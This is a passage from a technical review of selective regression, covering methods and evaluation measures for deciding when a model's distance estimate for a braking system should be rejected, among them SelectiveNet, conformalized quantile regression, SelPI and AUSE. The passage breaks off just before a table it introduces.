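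Driving data rarely include two independent true distances for the same image, so $a(x)$ is hard to obtain. A system that falls back on radar does not need $a(x)$, but one that defers to an expert who sees the same image does. Developers can also use the estimated model error to find where more training data would help. Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract any noise in the drug experiment.

### Training a gate with the predictor

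SelectiveNet, the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, trains a single network with three outputs: a prediction $f(x)$, a gate $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction $h(x)$ that is needed only during training. For $m$ examples and a target acceptance rate $c$, the loss for the first two is

$$L_{f,g} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,(f(x_i) - y_i)^2}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + w \max(0,\, c - \bar g)^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gate output and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is the selective risk, with the gate as a degree of acceptance. Its derivative with respect to one gate output is the example's squared error minus the current selective risk, divided by the sum of the gate outputs. Training therefore closes the gate on examples with above-average errors and opens it on the others. As the average falls, more examples exceed it, and without a penalty the gate would end up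 accepting only the easiest ones.

Suppose four examples have squared errors of 1, 4, 9 and 25, the target acceptance rate is 75%, and $w$ is 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used for images. For simplicity, the gate in this table is fully open or fully closed for each example.

| Accepted examples | Selective risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9.75 | 0 | 9.75 |
| First three | 4.67 | 0 | 4.67 |
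| First two | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| First only | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Accepting two examples gives the lowest total but misses the target. Doubling $w$ raises that total to 6.5, so accepting three becomes the best choice. The right weight depends on the size and units of the loss, so a value that works for a classifier may be far too small for squared distances. After training, Geifman and El-Yaniv use unlabelled data to choose a new threshold for the gate, which corrects the acceptance rate.

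The auxiliary output predicts the same target as $f$, but its loss weights every example equally. The full loss is the average of $L_{f,g}$ and this auxiliary loss. Without the auxiliary output, the network would concentrate on a fraction of the training set before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong fraction. Cheng and colleagues avoided a similar problem by first training their predictor alone.

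Geifman and El-Yaniv tested regression on only one dataset, 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. They compared SelectiveNet with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times (here 200) with random parts switched off and uses the variance of the outputs as the score. With no rejection, the mean squared errors were 38.5 for SelectiveNet and 39.0 for dropout. At an acceptance rate of 70%, SelectiveNet's error was 17% lower (27.9 compared with 33.7). At 50%, the difference was only 7%. SelectiveNet needs only one run per input. The comparison did not include a variance head or an error predictor, so it does not show whether joint training is better than either.

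SelectiveNet needs a separate model for each target acceptance rate, because the target affects both the gate and the prediction. Moving the threshold of an existing model takes less computation and seems safe for small changes, at least in classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained for 80% acceptance had an error rate of 2.40% when adjusted to accept 90%, about the same as the 2.43% of a model trained for 90%. But when the 90% model was adjusted to accept 70%, its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for a model trained for 70%.

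A gate also provides less information than an error predictor. A gate output of 0.6 is not an error in metres, so a braking function cannot compare it with a safety margin or a radar's expected error. The prediction for a rejected input may also be poor, since $f$ receives little training on such inputs, and this matters if the fallback combines that prediction with other measurements. Finally, the gate learns from training errors, so it learns little when the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

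### Scores for any regression model

Pugnana and colleagues propose an error score that works with any type of regression model. They draw random samples from the training data with replacement (bootstrapping) and refit the model to each one. From the refitted models they build a set of possible errors for each new input, and use either the variance of this set or the width of its central 95% as the score. The number of refits is the square root of the number of training examples, so 10,000 examples require 100 refits.

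With XGBoost, using the bootstrap scores to reject half the inputs lowered the mean squared error by about 45% on average, compared with 11% for the plug-in rule with training residuals. Part of that gap arises because the evaluation counted any run that missed its target acceptance rate as no improvement. With random forests, the bootstrap scores were not significantly better than the plug-in rule. They are most useful for models that overfit easily. Pugnana and colleagues did not test them on deep networks, where refitting the model so many times could take too much computation.

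The method also requires the original training data and the ability to retrain, so it does not help with a supplier's finished network. Scores based on a depth network's gradients avoid retraining but need access to its weights. A carmaker that can only run the network can still record predictions on its own labelled drives and train an error predictor on the residuals.

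## Using quantiles and prediction intervals to reject

Variance heads and most error predictors estimate the average size of an error. For a braking function, a bound may be more useful, such as the distance that the true value exceeds 95% of the time. This is the 5% quantile of the true distance for the given input. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a prediction interval that should contain the true distance 90% of the time. A system can use the interval's width as an error score or compare one of its bounds with a safety limit.

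### The pinball loss

A network learns a quantile if its loss penalises predictions that are too low and too high at different rates. For a quantile level $\tau$ and a prediction $q$, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q, \\ (1 - \tau)(q - y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At level 0.9 with a prediction of 10, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the true value is 12 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if it is 8. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each true value above the prediction and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each one below. These effects balance when nine times as many values lie below the prediction as above it, which happens at the 90% quantile.

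The level has to suit the errors the system must catch. In the earlier comparison of tolerances, input A had errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, and input B was accurate except for a 1% chance of a 30 m error. The ideal 90% interval is 6.6 m wide for A but only 1.7 m wide for B, because it can leave out the rare error. If that error is an overestimate, the 0.5% quantile is 30 m below the prediction for B and 5.2 m below it for A, so this quantile correctly ranks B as riskier for braking. But extreme quantiles are hard to learn, because only about five of every 1,000 similar training examples lie below the 0.5% quantile.

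Training two quantiles separately can also produce a lower bound above the upper one, a fault called quantile crossing. If the lower bound is 31 m and the upper bound is 29 m, the width is −2 m, and a rule based on width would treat this input as the most reliable. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that crossing was very rare for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Swapping the bounds gives a valid interval, but it is only 2 m wide. Rejecting the input is safer, since the network has evidently not learned its quantiles.

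Even when the lower bound is below the upper bound, a prediction interval can contain the true value less often than intended. Across 11 datasets, Romano and colleagues' quantile networks produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the true values on average. They also cite a test in which the share of true values inside 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

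### Scoring intervals and training the bounds directly

The interval score, or Winkler score, grades a whole interval. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should miss the true value with probability $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, L - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - U).$$

Lower scores are better. A 90% interval from 27 to 33 m scores 6 if it contains the true distance. If the true distance is 35 m, the score is 6 + 20 × 2 = 46. The score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the two bounds' pinball losses, so for a fixed pair of levels, training on the score or on that sum gives the same quantiles.

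Another approach is to train the bounds for the two properties people usually want from an interval, a narrow width and the right interval coverage. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, proposed the best-known loss of this kind, which they call quality-driven. For $n$ examples, of which the intervals capture $c$, *Prediction Intervals* (2020) writes it as

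$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i\,\text{captured}} (U_i - L_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\max\!\left(0,\; (1 - \alpha) - \frac{c}{n}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the average width of only the intervals that contain their true value. The review *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) explains that including the intervals that miss would shrink them further. The second term penalises interval coverage below the target, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

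This loss doesn't depend on how far an interval misses. Suppose the target coverage is 95%, and 19 inputs each need an interval 2 m wide while a twentieth needs one 40 m wide. Capturing all 20 gives an average width of 3.9 m. Missing the twentieth still meets the target and lowers the average to 2 m, whatever the width of the missed interval, so that interval can stay at 2 m too. The interval score does penalize the distance, so a 2 m interval that misses by 19 m scores 762, while a 40 m interval that contains the value scores 40.

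### Conformal prediction on nine frames

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to correct the intervals from any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts from a point prediction. Suppose the calibration set has nine frames and the intervals should contain the true distance at least 80% of the time. The table also lists bounds from a quantile network, which the second method uses. All values are in metres.

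| Frame | True distance | Prediction | Absolute residual | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distance outside bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 9 | 11 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 15 | 0.9 | 14 | 16 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 18 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 26 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 29 | 2.3 | 27 | 31 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 33.5 | 33 | 0.5 | 30 | 36 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 45 | 41 | 4.0 | 38 | 44 | 1.0 |
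| 8 | 49 | 50 | 1.0 | 45 | 55 | −4.0 |
| 9 | 66 | 57 | 9.0 | 50 | 64 | 2.0 |

Split conformal prediction has three steps:

1. Compute the absolute residuals on the calibration set.
2. Sort them and take the one with rank $(n + 1)(1 - \alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest residual is 4.0 m.
3. Give each new frame an interval of its prediction ± 4.0 m.

If the new frame and the nine calibration frames are exchangeable, the new residual is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest calibration residual, no matter how poor the model is.

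However, every interval is 8 m wide, whether the vehicle is 10 m or 57 m away. A limit on width would accept either every frame or none, so plain split conformal intervals cannot be used to choose which frames to reject.

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano and colleagues introduced, corrects the quantile network's bounds instead:

1. For each calibration frame, compute the larger of $L - y$ and $y - U$. This is the distance by which the true value lies outside the bounds, and it is negative if the value is inside.
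2. Take the eighth smallest of these numbers, which is 1.0 m.
3. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by 1.0 m.

The original bounds contained only five of the nine true distances, so the correction moves each bound outward by 1 m. An interval from 19 to 22 m becomes 18 to 23 m, and one from 48 to 60 m becomes 47 to 61 m, so the widths still differ. If the original bounds had been too wide, the correction would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

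Romano and colleagues compared 90% prediction intervals from neural networks on their 11 datasets. The average width, on a common scale, was 2.16 for split conformal prediction, 1.81 for an older method that divides each residual by a predicted error size, and 1.40 for CQR. With all three methods, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

That guarantee is an average over all inputs. If a fifth of frames are difficult, intervals that contain the true value on 95% of ordinary frames and 70% of difficult ones still satisfy it. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) proves that CQR's coverage for each input approaches the target level as data increase, provided the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles. The guarantee also does not apply to the accepted inputs alone, a problem that *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement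 rate control* (2023) addresses.

### Two rules for rejecting

The first rule rejects an input if its prediction interval is wider than a limit. If the interval is centered on the prediction and contains the true value, the error is at most half the interval's width. An error tolerance of 5 m therefore suggests a limit of 10 m.

The second rule compares the interval with a safety limit. The car in the earlier braking example needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the whole interval lies above 43.3 m, the car can keep going, and if the whole interval lies below, it should brake. If the interval includes 43.3 m, it doesn't determine whether the car should brake, so the system rejects the input and uses its fallback.

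| Interval (m) | Width (m) | Width rule (limit 10 m) | Safety-limit rule (43.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41–47 | 6 | accept | reject |
| 70–110 | 40 | reject | accept, keep going |
| 25–37 | 12 | reject | accept, brake |
| 38–60 | 22 | reject | reject |

The safety-limit rule is better when a single decision depends on the estimate and the limit is known at the time. It accepts the uncertain but harmless estimate at 70–110 m and rejects the narrow interval at 41–47 m. The width rule suits an estimate that several functions share, or a measurement that must be precise in both directions, such as the size of a machined part.

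CQR's correction adds 2 m to every interval's width. This leaves the ranking by width unchanged, so at a given acceptance rate the width rule rejects the same inputs with or without the correction. But the correction moves a lower bound of 44 m from above the safety limit to below it, so it can change which inputs the safety-limit rule rejects.

Ordinary CQR also guarantees only the total miss rate, so most misses could be on the dangerous side. Romano and colleagues describe a version that corrects each bound separately, which increased the average interval width from 1.40 to 1.58. If a car uses only the lower bound, the whole allowed miss rate can be assigned to that bound. A very low miss rate requires a large calibration set. For a rate of 0.1%, the set needs at least 999 frames, because with fewer, the rank in the second step exceeds the number of frames.

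### Rejecting on conformalized width

Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, apply the width rule to CQR intervals. They argue that conformal prediction accounts for the particular model's biases, while conditional variance does not. But their conformal correction is the same for every input, so it cannot show which inputs the model is biased on, and any improvement in the ranking must come from the quantile regression.

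They compared their width rule with the plug-in rule and with a method designed for fairness between groups, on four datasets about crime, insurance and law students. All methods used the same predictions, from a random forest, XGBoost or a quantile network, and accepted 80% to 95% of inputs. The width rule had the lowest error in 37 of the 48 combinations of dataset, model and acceptance rate. Eight of the 11 exceptions involved XGBoost on the Communities and COMPAS datasets. The width rule also did best on 20 of 25 further datasets.

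These results support interval width as a practical error score, but they do not show that it is better than a good variance estimate. The plug-in rule estimated the variance from only the ten most similar examples, even when the predictions came from a stronger model.

### SelPI: training the interval and the gates together

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, argue that width is a poor basis for rejection because it does not reveal when the interval itself is wrong. Their system, SelPI, is a single network that outputs two bounds, a prediction and two gates. A further output $v$ between 0 and 1 places the prediction inside the interval:

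$$\hat y = vU + (1 - v)L.$$

If the interval contains the true value, the error therefore cannot exceed the interval's width. The two remaining kinds of failure are an interval that misses the true value and a prediction at the wrong end of a wide interval, such as a prediction of 38 m in an interval from 20 to 40 m when the true distance is 22 m.

SelPI has one gate for the prediction interval and another for the point prediction. Both work like the gate in SelectiveNet, but the first weights a quality-driven interval loss and the second weights the squared error. The system answers only if both gates accept. If each gate accepts 85% of inputs, the lowest possible joint acceptance rate is 70%, which occurs when they reject entirely different inputs. A penalty in the training loss discourages the joint rate from falling below this minimum. As with SelectiveNet, each target acceptance rate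 needs its own model.

Rubi and Katz tested SelPI with 95% intervals on 18 tabular datasets and two image tasks, estimating bone age from X-rays and age from photographs of faces (IMDB-WIKI). For the main comparison, they ranked the same model's outputs by the gate, by interval width and by the actual loss (the oracle). They also trained ensembles of five interval models and ranked inputs by how much the members disagreed. The table gives medians over the tabular datasets. Its last column shows how much each ranking closed the gap in interval score between the width rule and the oracle.

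| Error score | AUROC for interval misses | AUROC for large point errors | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0% |
| Interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 | 87% (single-gate version) |
| Prediction gate | 0.71 | 0.65 | – |
| Ensemble, disagreement on the prediction | 0.58 | 0.61 | −62% |
| Ensemble, disagreement on the bounds | 0.59 | 0.58 | −55% |

An AUROC of 0.38 means the narrower intervals missed more often. At about 70% acceptance, the intervals the width rule accepted missed 11.3% of true values, while those the gates accepted missed 5.4%. The gates' intervals were 9.3% wider, but the part of the interval score that comes from misses was 71% lower. With 95% intervals, each unit of distance outside the interval adds 40 times as much to the score as a unit of width.

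The 87% comes from a simpler, one-gate version of SelPI, which beat the width rule on all 20 datasets. This version closed only 65% of the gap in prediction error. At the same acceptance rate, the two-gate version had lower prediction errors than the one-gate version on all 18 tabular datasets.

In the table, a "large" point error is one above the median among inputs whose interval contains the true value. This definition includes nearly half of all inputs and excludes those whose true value falls outside the interval, so the 0.72 is weak evidence about rare, very large errors. The negative values for the ensembles mean that disagreement ranked inputs worse than the ensemble's own width did. The gate closed more of its gap than disagreement did on every dataset where the comparison was possible. But each percentage is relative to a different model, so this does not show that SelPI's accepted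 predictions were better than the ensemble's.

The gates helped least where the noise was nearly constant. On power plant and air pollution data, they closed only about 15% of the gap in prediction error. On IMDB-WIKI, they closed 8% of the gap in interval score. SelectiveNet was more accurate there, with a mean absolute error of 6.3 years at acceptance rates of 70% to 80%, compared with 7.6 years for the best SelPI configuration. SelectiveNet also had lower errors on two nearly noise-free tabular datasets.

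SelPI has no finite-sample guarantee for the intervals it accepts. Even its acceptance rate can be far from the target when data are scarce. On the bone-age task, a model meant to accept 90% of inputs accepted 68% of the 200 test images.

### Does the result apply to ordinary quantile regression?

*Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) proves that if an interval's bounds are the true quantiles, its width is independent of whether it misses. Every input then has the same 5% chance of a miss, so width would predict misses with an AUROC of 0.5. The same is true of anything else computed from the input, including a gate. SelPI's AUROCs of 0.38 and 0.79 therefore measure faults in its intervals. Whether an interval misses depends on the model that produced it, although Rubi and Katz describe these measurements as independent of the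 underlying predictor.

The quality-driven loss could cause some of these faults. In the example with 20 inputs, missing the hardest input lowered the network's loss, and nothing forced that interval to be wide. But the loss does not always have this effect. For two equally common groups with normal noise, with standard deviations of 1 m and 3 m, the loss is lowest when the intervals contain about 98% of true values in the first group and 92% in the second. The wider intervals then miss more often, the opposite of what Rubi and Katz found.

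Joint training is another possible cause. When the gate closes on an input, that input has little weight in the interval loss, so its bounds may remain poor. The gate then appears to detect a bad interval that it helped to create. Comparing the gate with interval width on the same model removes differences in accuracy between models, but not this advantage.

A fairer test of the width rule uses a separately trained interval model. Rubi and Katz report this comparison in an appendix, where SelPI did better on prediction error for 16 datasets and worse for three. At 70% acceptance, SelPI had a lower error than the separate model on 14 of the 18 tabular datasets, and the median improvement was about 4%. On the naval propulsion data, SelPI's error was more than twice the separate model's. They do not report the interval score for this comparison, so the 87% applies only to models trained with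 the gate.

They also trained a gate on a frozen interval model, and at 50% acceptance its error was a median 5.6% higher than full SelPI's. Combined with the appendix results, this suggests that the frozen gate would beat the separate model's width rule on about ten of the 18 datasets and lose on eight. This rough calculation assumes that both sets of results refer to the same version of SelPI. On this estimate, a developer who already has an interval model has little reason to expect that adding a gate afterwards would reduce prediction errors.

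Feldman and colleagues provide more direct evidence on ordinary quantile regression. In simulated data with a low-noise majority group and a high-noise minority group, a network trained with the pinball loss produced 90% intervals that contained 80% of true values in the majority and 66% in the minority, even though the minority's intervals were about four times as wide. If width only separated the two groups, it would predict misses with an AUROC of about 0.56.

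The correlation between interval width and whether the interval contained the true value was below 0.1 on seven of nine real datasets and about 0.28 on the other two. Feldman and colleagues report only its size, so the direction is unknown. Width is probably a weak predictor of misses in ordinary quantile regression, but there is no good reason to expect the strong reversal in SelPI.

A developer can check this by sorting held-out inputs by interval width and counting the misses in each fifth. If the narrowest fifth of 95% intervals misses 12% of true values, a width rule will accept those misses without warning. To address this, Feldman and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for any correlation between width and misses. In the simulation, the penalty raised interval coverage to 87% in the majority and 83% in the minority, mainly by widening the minority's intervals.

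## Testing whether a score finds the large errors

A developer should test an error score on labelled data not used to build it. Researchers use several measures of how well a score finds the large errors, and which score is best can depend on the measure.

### Areas under the curve

The area under the risk-acceptance curve is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates. For the six invented frames A to F, the selective risks were 19.2, 10.2, 10.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0 m², so the area is 7.3 m². A smaller area is better. The area depends on both the model's accuracy and the order of the scores, which makes it useful for comparing complete systems. But acceptance rates of 50% and below count as much as higher ones, and few driving functions could use an estimator that rejects half its frames.

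Computer-vision researchers plot much the same curve against the fraction of inputs rejected, usually with mean absolute error (MAE), and call it a sparsification curve. They compare it with an oracle curve, which comes from rejecting inputs in order of their true error. The area between the two is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues give a formula for it, which amounts to

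$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{score}}(\alpha) - \text{MAE}_{\text{oracle}}(\alpha)}{\text{MAE}(0)}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction rejected and MAE(0) is the error with no rejection. Zero is the best possible value. The area under the random gain (AURG) instead measures how far the curve lies below the flat line expected from rejecting inputs at random, so higher is better. The table shows the MAE of the accepted frames, divided by the 3.5 m MAE of all six.

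| Frames rejected | By error score | By true error | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Averaging the gaps between columns gives an AUSE of 0.036 and an AURG of 0.43. Their sum, 0.47, is the oracle's gain over random rejection. This gain depends only on the model's errors, so for a single model, AUSE and AURG always rank scores in the same order, and reporting both adds little.

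AUSE can also be low when the score misses a large error. Suppose a model is off by 1 m on 99 frames and by 30 m on one, and the frame with the 30 m error has the 20th highest score. The AUSE is about 0.05, close to perfect, but a system that rejects the 10% of frames with the highest scores still accepts the 30 m error.

### Rank correlation and AUROC

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the absolute errors. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the six frames it is 0.93. Every position in the order counts equally, so if 990 of 1,000 errors are below 0.5 m, the correlation depends almost entirely on how well the score sorts those harmless errors.

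AUROC avoids this problem, but it depends on the tolerance. For the six frames, it is 0.875 at a tolerance of 5 m and 1 at 2.5 m or 7 m, because the score's only serious mistake is ranking the 3 m error above the 6 m one.

Two scores with the same AUROC can also miss very different numbers of failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames are failures. Score X ranks 90 of them first and the other ten last. Score Y spreads all 100 evenly through the top fifth of the ranking. Both have an AUROC of about 0.90. Rejecting the top 5% of frames catches 90 failures with X and 25 with Y. Rejecting the top 20% still catches 90 with X, but all 100 with Y.

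AUROC is also imprecise when failures are rare. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07 with ten failures and 0.02 with 100, if the frames are independent.

### Why the oracle is out of reach

AUSE uses the oracle's order as the target. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, a work in progress from computational chemistry, Pernot (2022) argues that this target is unrealistic for scores that estimate a standard deviation. An error is a random draw, so if the standard deviation for an image is 2 m, the error might be 0.1 m or 4 m. Large errors should therefore come mostly from inputs with high predicted uncertainty, but small errors can come from any input. The oracle would be a fair target only if every error were exactly as large as its predicted standard deviation.

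The clearest case is a model whose errors follow the same Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, on every input. The mean absolute error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

Rejecting the half of inputs with the largest true errors keeps only errors below $0.67\,\sigma$, with a mean of about $0.32\,\sigma$. A score computed in advance cannot predict which inputs those are, so whichever half it rejects, the expected error of the rest remains $0.80\,\sigma$. Every score, including the best possible one, therefore has an AUSE of about 0.57, apart from sampling variation.

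Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues simulated this case. Uncertainty estimates from the true distribution, the best available source, had an AUSE of 0.59. One of their trained models had a slightly better AUSE of 0.57, a difference that can only be due to chance. When the noise varied with the input, the true distribution's AUSE was 0.23. An AUSE of 0.3 could therefore come from a poor score on one dataset and an excellent score on another.

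The same limit applies to rank correlation. Pernot reports that even correct uncertainties typically reach a correlation of only around 0.5 with absolute error.

### A simulated reference curve

Pernot replaces the oracle with the curve that would result if the predicted standard deviations were correct:

1. For each test input, draw a simulated error from a distribution with mean zero and the predicted standard deviation.
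2. Reject inputs in order of predicted standard deviation, and record the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the simulated errors that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (Pernot uses 500), and plot the average curve with a band that contains 95% of the simulated values at each point.
4. Plot the curve for the actual errors on the same axes.

The average curve is close to the square root of the mean predicted variance of the accepted inputs, so the simulation is needed mainly to find the band. If a large test set has equal numbers of inputs with predicted variances of 1, 4, 9 and 25 m², the reference RMSE is 3.1 m with no rejection, 2.2 m after rejecting a quarter and 1.6 m after rejecting half.

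| Actual curve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Inside the band | Errors agree with the predicted standard deviations |
| Below the band | Predicted standard deviations are too large |
| Above the band | Predicted standard deviations are too small |
| Flat while the reference falls | The score does not track the errors |
| Partly inside, partly outside | Some ranges of the score are wrong |

Pernot recommends RMSE because it makes the average reference curve independent of the shape of the error distribution. The band still depends on the shape and is wider for heavy-tailed errors. He also advises against dividing the curves by the overall error, since that would hide standard deviations that are consistently too large or too small.

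The sum of the absolute gaps between the actual and reference curves at 100 rejection rates summarises the comparison. Its limit is the 95th percentile of the same sum for simulated errors. For a random forest's predictions on a materials dataset, the sum was 9.5, above the limit of 1.1, because the standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large. Dividing them all by $\sqrt{2}$ reduced the sum to 0.77, below the new limit of 0.83. This correction did not change the order of the scores, so AUSE and AUROC could not have shown the problem or the improvement.

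However, a score can pass this test and still be useless for rejection. If the noise varies but a variance head outputs the correct average variance for every input, the reference and actual curves are both flat and agree. The test only checks whether the predicted standard deviations fit the errors, so a developer has to compare several scores to find out whether one of them could reject more of the large errors. The developer also has to convert gates and other scores without units to standard deviations before using the test.

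### Comparing predicted and observed error in bins

A more direct check is to sort the test inputs by predicted standard deviation, divide them into bins, and compare the predicted and observed RMSE in each bin. A plot of the results is called a reliability diagram. A related check is to divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation. The variance of these ratios should be close to 1 in each bin.

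Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, uses simulated data to show that overall averages can look right even when the uncertainties don't identify the large errors. He took correct uncertainties for 5,000 predictions and shuffled them so they no longer matched their inputs. The mean squared error was still 0.98 times the mean predicted variance. The variance of the ratios of error to uncertainty did reveal the fault, because it was 53.8 instead of about 1. But when he replaced the uncertainties with random values close to their average, both checks gave results near 1, even though these values contained no information about the errors.

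Using fewer, larger bins makes the variance estimates more precise but can hide local faults. With Gaussian errors, a variance estimated from 50 inputs has a relative standard error of 20%, compared with 4.5% for 1,000 inputs. In a dataset on perovskites, a class of crystals, Pernot found that the smaller uncertainties looked well calibrated with 20 bins, but with 30, the ratios in one bin had almost no variance. That bin contained a group of predictions with errors below $10^{-8}$ and stated uncertainties of around 0.01, which the original analysis, with 15 bins, had not shown. The curve of RMSE against rejection rate, which needs no bins, dropped sharply to zero at this group.

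Sorting by the score alone can also miss faults that depend on the input. Suppose a system predicts a variance of 4 m² for every frame in a set, half taken by day and half at night, but the true variance is 2 m² by day and 6 m² at night. The average is correct, so the bin passes the check, but the system underestimates its errors at night. A developer should therefore repeat the check in groups defined by lighting, distance and other conditions that could affect the error.

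### Why AUSE cannot compare different models

AUSE divides by the model's own error, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose one model has errors of 4, 6, 8 and 10 m and a score that orders them perfectly, which gives an AUSE of 0. A second model has errors of 1, 1, 2 and 2 m and a score that orders them backwards, which gives an AUSE of 0.39. At every acceptance rate, the second model's accepted predictions have a mean absolute error of at most 2 m, while the first model's is at least 4 m.

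Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found the same effect with a network that estimates disparity, the shift of each pixel between the two images of a stereo camera. As they added noise to the images, the average error rose from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels, but AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099. They take this as evidence that the network quantifies its uncertainty well under noise. That may be true, but the better AUSE is not a reason to prefer the noisier images.

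Two equally accurate models can have very different AUSE values. For the image that could show a car at 28 m or a wider one at 32 m, predicting 30 m always gives an error of 2 m. Predicting 28 m gives an error of 0 or 4 m, which also averages 2 m. On a large set of such images, AUSE is 0 for the first prediction and about 0.69 for the second, because only the oracle can separate the errors of 0 m from those of 4 m. In a similar test by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, an ensemble that predicted the average of two possible values had an AUSE of 0.007, compared with 0.58 for a model that could represent both values.

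Their study compared AUSE, Spearman's correlation, negative log-likelihood (NLL) and calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies. They found calibration error the most stable and easiest to interpret. AUSE was the next most stable, and all four measures became stable with about 1,000 test examples. But calibration error does not measure how well a score ranks errors by size, and 1,000 examples are too few to test a score on rare failures.

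They also advise against Spearman's correlation, partly because it was close to zero in all their tests. Those values look like a calculation error. The ensemble with an AUSE of 0.007 must have ordered the errors almost perfectly, so its correlation should be close to 1, but they report −0.04. For the data with varying noise, the formula they used to generate the noise implies a correlation of about 0.5 for the true distribution, but they report 0.03. A stronger reason to avoid Spearman's correlation is that it gives too much weight to harmless errors.

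Developers should use AUSE only to compare scores for the same predictor. To compare systems with different predictors, they can use the total loss, which combines the errors on accepted inputs with a penalty for rejections.

### Measures that match the cost of rejection

Schneider and colleagues investigated which common measures rank models by this total cost when the system applies the plug-in rule with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each rejection. Because $\lambda$ may be unknown when a benchmark comes out, they asked whether a measure gives the same ranking as the total cost averaged over some distribution of $\lambda$, called a prior.

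They prove that the area under the risk-acceptance curve, AUROC and calibration error do not do this for any prior. The total cost is a sum over inputs, so changing one input's predicted variance changes the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs' variances are. This is not true of ranking measures. In one of their examples, two inputs have squared errors of 1 and 0. Raising the first input's predicted standard deviation from 0.1 to 10 lowers the area from 0.75 to 0.25 if the second's is 1, but leaves it at 0.25 if the second's is 0.01. The same argument rules out AUSE, which they did not analyse.

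The proof applies to systems with a penalty for each rejection. If a team instead fixes the fraction of inputs to reject, the decision about one input depends on the others. The area under the curve then equals the average selective risk when every acceptance rate is equally likely. That assumption is questionable for a system that must answer most inputs, but it is coherent.

Mean squared error matches the total cost only if rejection is infinitely expensive, so that the system answers everything. The Gaussian NLL matches it if all prices and predicted variances exceed some small value $\varepsilon$ and the prior density is $\varepsilon/\lambda^2$. The average cost for one input is then

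$$\int_\varepsilon^{\sigma^2} \lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\, d\lambda + (y-\mu)^2 \int_{\sigma^2}^\infty \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda^2}\, d\lambda = \varepsilon\left(\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is the NLL multiplied by $2\varepsilon$, plus a constant. The first integral covers prices low enough for the system to reject the input, and the second covers the rest. This prior is implausible because it concentrates on rejections that cost almost nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ m², half the weight is on prices below 0.02 m², which makes a rejection no worse than a 14 cm error. Only 0.2% is on prices above 6 m².

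Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a plausible prior over rejection penalties and using the average loss as the measure, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. Suppose penalties of 2, 6 and 12 m² are equally likely, and a frame has a squared error of 36 m². If its predicted variance is 4 m², the system rejects it only at the lowest penalty, for an average loss of (2 + 36 + 36)/3 = 24.7 m². If its predicted variance is 20 m², the system rejects it at all three penalties, for an average loss of 6.7 m².

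Their experiments draw the penalty for a rejection from a beta distribution that peaks at 10% of the variance of the true values, so the penalty depends on the test data. Adding more distant vehicles to a test set would increase the variance, and therefore the assumed penalty, even if the braking function had not changed. A team that knows its application should set the penalties in its own units.

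On five public datasets, they ranked ten regression models by each measure and by the actual cost of selective prediction. The table gives the median agreement between each measure's ranking and the ranking by cost as Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

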